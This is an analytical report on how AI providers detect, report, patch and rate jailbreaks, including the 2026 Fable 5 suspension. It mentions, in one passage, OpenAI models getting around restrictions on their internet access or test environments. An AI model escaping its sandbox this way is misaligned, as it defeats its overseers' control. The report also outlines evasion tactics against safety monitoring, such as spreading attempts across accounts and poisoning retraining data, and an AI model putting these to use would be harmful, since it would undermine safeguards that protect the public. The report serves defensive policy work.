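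Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, so providers can look for customers who repeatedly trigger their classifiers. Even a crude count can separate them from ordinary customers. If classifiers wrongly block 0.05% of harmless queries, the rate Anthropic measured for its January system, and a typical customer sends 1,000 queries a month, that customer will average one false alarm every two months and have only about a one-in-5,800 chance of five or more in a given month. Someone who makes 200 attempts at a jailbreak and has half of them blocked will trigger the classifiers 100 times.

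Counting blocked requests per account can't separate attackers from security professionals whose legitimate work is often blocked, and it fails if the attacker uses many accounts. An attacker who spreads 100 blocked requests evenly over 50 accounts has only two per account, and about 9% of ordinary customers would have two or more. To catch this attacker, the provider has to compare traffic across accounts, so it must store that traffic for a while. This is Anthropic's main argument for storing all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 With Trust-Based AI Access* notes that the stored data also helps Anthropic find and reduce false alarms.

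The companies' threat reports show some of what these investigations find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 and traced it to what it called a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets, and a few of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community with a website full of copied academic work. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts.

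The Russian campaign may not have needed a jailbreak, since writing posts for a think tank is an ordinary request. Threat reports also cover only the misuse a company found, so they can't show how much it missed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's monitoring from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across "most" internal and external uses, and that it examines alerts from employees' use of a model before releasing it to the public. This may expose some weaknesses early. But OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its own models got around restrictions on their internet access or test environments. The figures EconoTimes gives concern stopping such models, for example within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and are little evidence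 of how well OpenAI detects customers' jailbreaks.

### What log review misses

A disguise that gets a request past the live classifier may also get it past the automated reviewer, and people at Anthropic mostly see only what the system has flagged.

The failed attempts may also be in another company's logs, because someone can perfect a prompt like Barton-Cooper's on one company's model and then use it on another's, where they have no suspicious history.

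Anthropic deletes stored business traffic after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If a private group has been using a jailbreak for 90 days when somebody reports it, and none of the earlier use was flagged, Anthropic can't see the first 60 days of misuse or tell when it began.

Review may identify the account used for misuse without identifying the person responsible. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Losing an account also does little to deter a criminal like Trim, who claimed to have paid a reseller $4 for access.

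### The privacy cost of retention

Anthropic has to store the prompts and answers of many innocent customers to catch a small number of attackers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the June rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated, and gave them no way to opt out. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to Willing, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt them. Anthropic said it would not train models on the stored data, but that doesn't help a law firm whose rules forbid storing client documents with an outside company.

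Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes Fable 5.2, still lists 30 days as the default. A temporary exemption for eligible organisations covers only their own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Willing's headline, which says that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, overstates the change.

Both companies are now trying to look for patterns without holding the data. OpenAI's older zero-retention systems judge each interaction separately, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. The replacement for those systems, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).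 OpenAI's developer documentation requires customers who use it with zero retention to set up storage that they control.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. This is good for privacy but makes it harder for Anthropic to learn of new jailbreaks. A customer's security team might shut out an intruder without realising that the intruder had used a new jailbreak, or might realise it and not tell Anthropic. OpenAI at least receives a signal, so it may learn that something is wrong, but without the prompt it may not know which wording to train its classifiers against.

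### Bounties and open channels

Providers depend more on outside reports when they can detect fewer jailbreaks themselves. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the company's closed programme, which researchers apply to join through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Accepted researchers get free access to a test version with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced live system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current terms focus on biology. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets detailed answers to a wide range of harmful biology questions. The company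 supplies the questions and grades the answers on an internal scale.

Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. The programme also aims to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, so submissions can expose gaps in log review.

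Anthropic runs a much more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it announced together with a draft framework for rating the severity of such jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Anthropic doesn't pay finders, but they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected companies.

| Programme | Who may join | Top reward | What finders may publish |
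|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No findings without permission |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Anyone | None | Findings, once they have agreed the timing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology (April–June 2026) | Invited or accepted applicants | $25,000 | No findings without permission |

OpenAI reserved its $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five test questions, with smaller discretionary rewards for partial success.

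These rewards are modest for the work involved. Tests of Anthropic's January classifiers are consistent with a rate of at most one universal jailbreak per 570 hours of testing. If the current system is as strong, an average tester could expect at most about $61 an hour from a $35,000 prize, and most would earn nothing. An expert who could find one in a 40-hour week would make $875 an hour. The programme therefore appeals mainly to people who already have good reason to think they will succeed.

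OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to nearly $172,000 in November, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026). That amount is for exceptional critical flaws, so it doesn't show what a jailbreak typically earns.

### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) run bounties for conventional security flaws, such as ways to read other users' data, but exclude jailbreaks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products and Meta up to $30,000. The institute's summary lists Meta's bounties as covering catastrophic risks, but its detailed table lists only privacy and security. The institute found no public bounty programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

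Google says it made the exclusion because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Google could be right that no single fix will end jailbreaks, but the same is true of software flaws, and it pays for reports of those. The company should also want early reports of problems that take a long time to fix.

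Google directs users to the reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but had nowhere to describe the jailbreak that produced it. They got no acknowledgement of their feedback. xAI asks people to email its safety team. Barton-Cooper emailed a report to that address in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

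Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some of this silence comes from fear of lawsuits, because a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. As support, they mention that OpenAI backed, and later stopped backing, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. That shows that at least one company worries about liability, but having too few staff to answer messages would explain xAI's reply equally well.

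### Secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the paid programmes' NDAs never expire. In conventional software security, people who found a flaw traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, and then published. In the meantime, they could privately warn other affected companies. The AI companies' NDAs leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

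They also object that the companies grade the reports themselves, often using unpublished criteria. A company that advertises how well its safeguards held up has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for several developers and has good contacts at others. Even so, in Gleave's experience, companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix.

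There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. The most important, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves accept, is that someone could do harm with a jailbreak published before the provider fixes it. The test questions also need protection, because anyone who knew them could build a jailbreak that worked only on those questions and claim the prize. Even a fixed jailbreak can remain dangerous for a while, since close variants may still work and other companies may not have fixed it in their own models.

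These are good reasons to withhold prompts and harmful answers, perhaps for a long time, but they don't justify permanently forbidding a finder to say that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it. The danger to other companies' models is actually a reason to tell those companies about the jailbreak.

Anthropic allows publication of cyber jailbreaks, so it evidently doesn't consider permanent silence necessary in every field. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from biology to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government's order had led it to suspend Fable 5. That is plausible, but biology also differs from software in ways that favour caution. No one can reduce people's susceptibility to a pathogen as quickly as defenders can patch a vulnerable program, which often takes only days.

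They ask companies for NDAs that protect prompts and harmful answers but let finders inform governments and other affected companies and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms. They also want published grading criteria, an independent appeal and programmes that stay open all year. Anthropic's biology programme already takes reports at any time, but its current terms still have the secrecy rules and internal grading that they criticised in August. OpenAI's November account gives outside finders no new right to publish. It lets employees flag safety incidents for possible publication, and disagreements go to an internal advisory group.

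### A clearing house for jailbreaks

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, so that a finder would have to report a jailbreak only once. The clearing house would check the finder's identity and grade the jailbreak against a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for fixes, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the companies. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

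Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated between companies and the people who find flaws in their software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early step that depends on whether the AI companies are willing to take part.

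Coordination may not lead to a fix, however. The researcher who worked with Carnegie Mellon's team in July says a Claude jailbreak still worked after it was supposedly resolved. Published repair times would therefore mean little unless somebody tested the fixes. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would also want to steal a clearing house's collection of working jailbreaks for the strongest models.

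Companies have reasons to hesitate before sharing jailbreak reports with the government, and a provider may prefer to investigate a report first. Amazon's findings on Fable 5 preceded a government order that took the model off the market, and Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon. But a common grading standard would at least give officials a basis for deciding whether a report was alarming.

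A narrower form of sharing already exists under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

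### Report, publish, keep or sell

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, publish it, keep it or sell it. The appeal of a bounty depends on both the size of the prize and the chance of being paid. If a finder thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic will accept a jailbreak as new and universal, Anthropic's $35,000 prize is worth $14,000 to them on average. Clear public criteria that made the finder 80% sure would double that to $28,000 without a larger prize.

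Payment is also limited to certain jailbreaks. A narrow biology jailbreak doesn't qualify for Anthropic's bounty, and even the best cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 earns nothing through the open channel. Some finders can legitimately sell their jailbreaks elsewhere, since Hall's company, 0DIN, buys jailbreaks of many companies' models. Others may get more money from a criminal buyer, a risk Anthropic has warned about, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note.

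When a provider replies slowly, finders have more reason to publish, because a public post may force a quick fix and gets them credit either way. While a bounty is open, finders who hope to be paid have a reason to report early, since somebody else may report the same jailbreak first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme lasted only two months, though, and a person who found a jailbreak the week after it closed had a reason to wait for the next one.

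Legal protection matters most to people outside the bounty programmes. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules, and the promises not to sue that usually protect security researchers may not apply if a company excludes jailbreaks. Accepted bounty participants have permission to attack a test version of the model. Independent researchers have to check a jailbreak from an ordinary account, where it looks like misuse, and they may lose the account before they send the report.

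## How a known jailbreak is patched, and how fast

After a provider receives a report, it has to confirm that the jailbreak works, train its safeguards to block it, and check that the updated safeguards don't block too many honest customers. The training can take less than an hour, but the other steps can take days or weeks, and the jailbreak usually keeps working in the meantime.

### The steps of a patch

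The provider first reproduces the jailbreak and tests how much harmful content it unlocks. Piet and colleagues automated a version of this check. Their system separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the request it carries, then tries that part with ten harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. If a small test model gives harmful answers to at least five, the system counts the prompt as a universal jailbreak. It recognised 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

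Next, a language model writes many variants of the jailbreak, and engineers retrain a classifier on these variants and harmless requests. If they are in a hurry, they can also lower the classifier's threshold, though this causes more false alarms. Before deploying the new version, they test whether it stops the jailbreak and how many more harmless requests it blocks.

Finally, the provider can run the new classifier over its stored logs to look for earlier uses of the jailbreak. A match may lead to a ban or show that somebody got dangerous help, but Anthropic's logs of business traffic mostly go back only 30 days.

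Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives times for some of these steps. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

### Blocking a whole class of jailbreaks

A provider could block the exact wording of a reported prompt within minutes, but anyone could get past the block by rewording the prompt. Even a weak jailbreak may be developed into a much better one. Anthropic reports that government testers used an automated system to refine a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. To be useful, a patch therefore has to stop variants of the reported prompt that nobody has sent yet.

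In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of doing this from a handful of examples. No defence had stopped every jailbreak, so they proposed that providers watch for new ones and quickly block the whole class. They tested this with six published attack strategies on three language models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. For each strategy, they took as little as one successful example, had a language model make 1,000 attempts at writing variants for other harmful requests, and retrained the classifier. They then tested the classifier on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on modified versions it had not seen.

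After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. In the two tests combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained without the variants and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a simple filter. The filter worked well against the same strategies but much less well against unseen variants, presumably because its patterns matched the examples' wording too closely.

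The experiment used ready-made modified attacks, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to look for a way around it. The method also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and that little harm happens before the patch. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its early classifiers, split by date into two halves. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic because people wrote the later attacks without knowing how the retrained classifier would behave, but that also means they couldn't adapt to it. The false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

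*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used classifier blocked only 12% of attacks of one unfamiliar type. The paper's own classifier, which is much smaller, flags prompts unlike its training data and is retrained on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, though the slowest case took 38.

Retraining a classifier on reported jailbreaks also gives attackers a way to corrupt it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that if tampered reports supply 1% of the training data, the classifier can start blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones. A provider therefore has to check the examples generated from outside reports before it can safely retrain on them, which takes time.

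### A detector that retrains itself

Jailbreaks also change gradually, without anyone reporting each new version. Piet and colleagues used their ten months of data from 2023 to test whether a detector could keep up without people labelling new examples. They first trained it on one month of prompts that people had labelled as jailbreaks or harmless. Each week after that, the detector labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on all the prompts so far, treating its labels as correct.

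| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month, then left fixed | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% |

The fixed detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the beginning and 5.5% nine months later. The self-trained detector kept up because each round of training prepared it for the next small change.

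A detector that retrains on its own labels needs enough human labels to start with, however, because if it labels a new jailbreak as harmless, it then trains on that mistake. When Piet and colleagues gave it only one week of human labels, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even with a looser limit of 0.3% on false alarms. Retraining on human labels under the same conditions reduced the share missed to 0.2%.

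The data also made the task fairly easy. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks paired a prompt drawn at random from a set of 76 with different requests, and the senders weren't trying to get past this detector. The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two types of automated attack that were missing from the data. The check with ten harmful requests caught 51% and 79%, because it depends on what a prompt does, not how it looks. A provider could use that check to find new kinds of jailbreak and self-training to follow gradual changes.

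### Why a patch is less certain than a software fix

Retraining a classifier to block a jailbreak changes how the classifier scores a vast number of requests, including harmless ones, and engineers can only estimate from samples how often the new version fails. Software patches sometimes fail too, but a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines, which a jailbreak doesn't have, and confirm that the input that triggered the flaw no longer does.

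Suppose a patched jailbreak still works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries it 69 times has an even chance of getting through at least once. The failed attempts would leave a record of blocked requests, so the jailbreak is less dangerous if somebody reviews the logs.

A later update can also undo a patch. OpenAI therefore uses regression tests, which retry old failures on a new version, to check that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Without such tests, a provider might not learn that an old jailbreak works again until somebody uses it.

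Hosted models have one large advantage over installed software, which is that a patch reaches every customer at once. A software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch. The Record reports that US federal agencies must now install patches for the most dangerous flaws within 72 hours, and that deadline doesn't include the time the company takes to develop the patch.

### Published times to fix

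The best-documented patch is for Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but with too little detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops variants.

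The work took about two weeks, far longer than the few hours that Anthropic had reported for training and evaluation in 2025. During that time, the company also reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Customers could not use the jailbreak during this time because Anthropic had suspended the model three days after launch. CNAS reports that the government issued its order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, so a provider under pressure may not get two weeks to work on a patch while its model is still on sale.

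Most other published patch times are for security flaws in products built around a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an attacker could combine them to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The security company Aurascape (2025) says in a press release that it reported a different flaw in the same product on 4 August 2025 and that OpenAI patched it within two weeks.

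| What needed fixing | Time to fix after the report |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that a classifier adjustment can stop | Often 1–10 days (Anthropic's 2025 estimate) |
| Fundamental weaknesses in the safeguards | Weeks to months (Anthropic's 2025 estimate) |
| Amazon's technique on Fable 5 | About two weeks |
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | One business day |
| Another flaw in ChatGPT Agent | Within two weeks |

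A fundamental weakness takes longer to patch because more examples may not fix it. Anthropic, for instance, had to replace its separate request and answer classifiers with the exchange classifier.

These times probably make repairs look faster than they usually are, since companies choose which successes to publish. They don't include the Claude jailbreak that reportedly still worked after Anthropic had marked it as resolved. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it has set no deadline for finishing the work.

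Repeated testing may matter more than the speed of any one fix. From May to August 2025, the UK institute attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week and worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some problems required changes to the product or to how OpenAI enforced its rules, and others more classifier training. Towards the end, the institute triggered many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring before it could find a universal jailbreak, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

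### How many jailbreaks are open at once

A jailbreak is open from the moment somebody finds it until it stops working. Suppose people find a serious jailbreaks a month on average, and each stays open for W months on average. Over a long period of T months they find aT jailbreaks, which are open for a total of aTW jailbreak-months. Dividing by T gives the average number open at any moment:

average number open = a × W

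Under Little's law, a result from the study of queues, the average number of open jailbreaks equals the number found per month multiplied by how many months each stays open. If two serious jailbreaks are found each month and each stays open for two weeks (about half a month), the average is 2 × 0.5, or about one open at any moment.

Under a Poisson distribution with an average of one, no serious jailbreak is open about 37% of the time, and two or more are open about 26% of the time. A provider can halve the average by making jailbreaks twice as hard to find or by fixing them twice as fast.

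In 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would be available on 10–20% of days, or less. If each takes five days to fix, 10% corresponds to a new public jailbreak about every seven weeks, and 20% to one about every three weeks. The forecast excluded jailbreaks that their finders keep private.

Hall counted 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8. By the same formula, if such jailbreaks stayed open for two weeks on average, people would have to find more than 180 new ones a month to keep 91 open. More likely, many stayed open much longer, perhaps because Anthropic considered them minor or didn't know about them. Hall doesn't rate their severity, so the count can't be compared with the one serious jailbreak in the example above.

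### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Companies usually measure repair time from the day they receive a report, but someone can misuse a jailbreak from the day they discover it. If a group secretly uses a jailbreak for 90 days before anyone reports it, and the provider fixes it two days after the report, the group had 92 days to use it, while the provider can accurately state a repair time of two days.

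A few secret jailbreaks can therefore dominate the average time to fix. Suppose two serious jailbreaks are found each month. Nine in ten are reported to the provider at once and stay open for a week, while one in ten stays secret and works for 300 days. The average time to fix is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 300, or about 36 days. About 2.4 jailbreaks are open at any moment, and about two of those are secret. Halving the repair time for reported jailbreaks would reduce the number open by only 9%, while halving the life of secret ones would reduce it by 41%.

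*What Victims Take Away* (2026) covers amateur players who attacked each other's defences with prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). When players changed a defence after a breach, the median delay was 2.9 hours, but after 73% of breaches the defence's owner took no recorded action within a week. Later attacks of the same type succeeded 55% of the time against defences that were left unchanged. Providers have full-time staff, and Anthropic is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels, but providers can only respond to breaches they know about.

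Anthropic's 2025 report argues that a misuser is unlikely to keep a highly effective universal jailbreak secret for long, because bounty hunters, hobbyists and other testers are searching too. How long a jailbreak stays secret depends on how hard it is to find. If people who would report it rediscover it once every two months on average, it will stay secret for about two months on average. If they would need five years to find it, it will probably keep working until the provider changes the system for some other reason.

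A provider can patch a secret jailbreak by accident. Anthropic found that training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against entirely different ones, so a patch for a reported jailbreak may also block a secret one. The provider won't know this has happened, and unless it searches its old logs with the new classifier, it may never learn that anyone had used the secret jailbreak.

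## Rating the severity of a jailbreak, and the Fable 5 suspension

A provider should decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, and whether to take the model offline in the meantime, based on how much harm the jailbreak makes possible. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much harm one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 made possible, and they had no agreed way to rate it. That jailbreak kept the model off the market for 19 days.

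### How the suspension happened

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Within days, US officials learned of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. CNAS, writing during the suspension, also mentions researchers at "several other companies", but Anthropic understood that the government had heard of only one potential jailbreak.

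At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

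According to CNAS, the US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. In a guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

Export controls were an odd tool for this problem. They restrict who may use a technology, but a jailbreak works equally well for everyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, Americans could have kept using the jailbreak.

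On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day, with a classifier retrained to block Amazon's technique. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The case for the order and the case against it

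The government has said little in public. According to CNAS, the administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Amazon is credible because it has a large security staff. It also had a commercial reason not to exaggerate, since it sells access to Claude through its cloud service, although it develops competing models too.

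Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Three days after launch, officials had a credible report that those safeguards had failed in at least one way, and they couldn't yet know how far the failure went. Given the model's capabilities and that uncertainty, a short pause is defensible, even if most such reports turn out to be minor.

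Anthropic objected to both the procedure and the substance of the order. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen were few, minor and already known.

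The company then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Claude model. If these results are right, the order didn't deprive attackers of any capability they needed, because the other models stayed on sale.

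Anthropic also argued that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers have found narrow jailbreaks in every frontier model they have studied closely, so the argument is hard to dispute as a point about consistency. It is less convincing as an objection to that Friday's decision, because officials may have doubted that the jailbreak was narrow.

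### What the public evidence leaves open

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have stopped. Almost all the public details of their report come from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from an unfavorable assessment.

The complaint that Anthropic did not fix the jailbreak promptly is impossible to check without knowing when the company first heard of it. The order came three days after the release, and retraining and testing the classifier later took about two weeks, so Anthropic probably could not have completed a fix before the order. It could have switched the model off sooner, but it considered the finding too minor to justify that.

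The comparison tests show that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not what the same technique would have found in more difficult code. The flaws were also already known, so they may have been in the models' training data. A better test would give jailbroken Fable 5 and the weaker models the same unfamiliar software with unpublished flaws, and compare what they find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

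It also omits how reliably each model found the flaws. The phrase "could identify" applies both to a model that reports five vulnerabilities, four of them real, and to one that reports 200, including the same four. The first model saves an attacker a lot of work, while the second leaves the attacker to do most of it.

The exploit code is harder for Anthropic to explain. Its 12 June statement mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, and the exploit demonstration appeared in its 30 June account. Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor and involving only routine defensive work, yet its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development in the high-risk class. Both can be true if the exploit was very simple, as the tests on weaker models suggest, because a request in a high-risk class can still produce an answer that helps nobody.

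The government's own testers gave Anthropic some support. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix. According to Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, CAISI agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was more guarded. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

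On balance, the evidence favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. The public record doesn't show whether officials should have known this on 12 June.

### Why a count of jailbreaks misleads

A count of Fable 5's jailbreaks would give Amazon's technique the same weight as a universal jailbreak that let anyone carry out a complete cyberattack. A model with 50 jailbreaks like Amazon's might be much safer than a model with one universal jailbreak, but a count would make it look less safe.

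The number of jailbreaks also depends on how people count them. Amazon's report described one technique, several vulnerabilities and one exploit, which a reader could count as one jailbreak or half a dozen. Hall's count of 11 old jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 has the same problem.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When it restored the model, Anthropic said the industry hadn't agreed on how to describe a jailbreak's severity, so developers couldn't tell which findings were most urgent and governments couldn't tell when to act. It had begun drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a fuller draft was published on 3 July.

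The draft covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 for findings that pose no real risk to CJS-4 for critical ones. The three levels in between are low, medium and high. To reach a level, a reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick the good answers out of many bad ones.
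- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

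Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill, though they are easily confused. One jailbreak might take an expert in language models days to get working, then give a complete beginner in hacking a finished exploit. Another might work on the first try but produce something only an experienced hacker could use.

The reviewer adds up the four scores and looks up the level for the total. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, and adding scores is a natural way to get such a scale. Suppose the severity of a jailbreak is a product of four factors:

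severity = gain × breadth × ease × discoverability

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(severity) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If each axis score is roughly the logarithm of its factor, each extra point in the total multiplies severity by the same amount, much as on an earthquake magnitude scale. Anthropic doesn't derive its scale this way and says only that it is "logarithmic in spirit", so the scores are still matters of judgement.

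Counting jailbreaks is misleading because severity rises exponentially from one level to the next. Anthropic gives no exact multiple, but if each level were four times as serious as the one below it, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 64 low ones (4 × 4 × 4).

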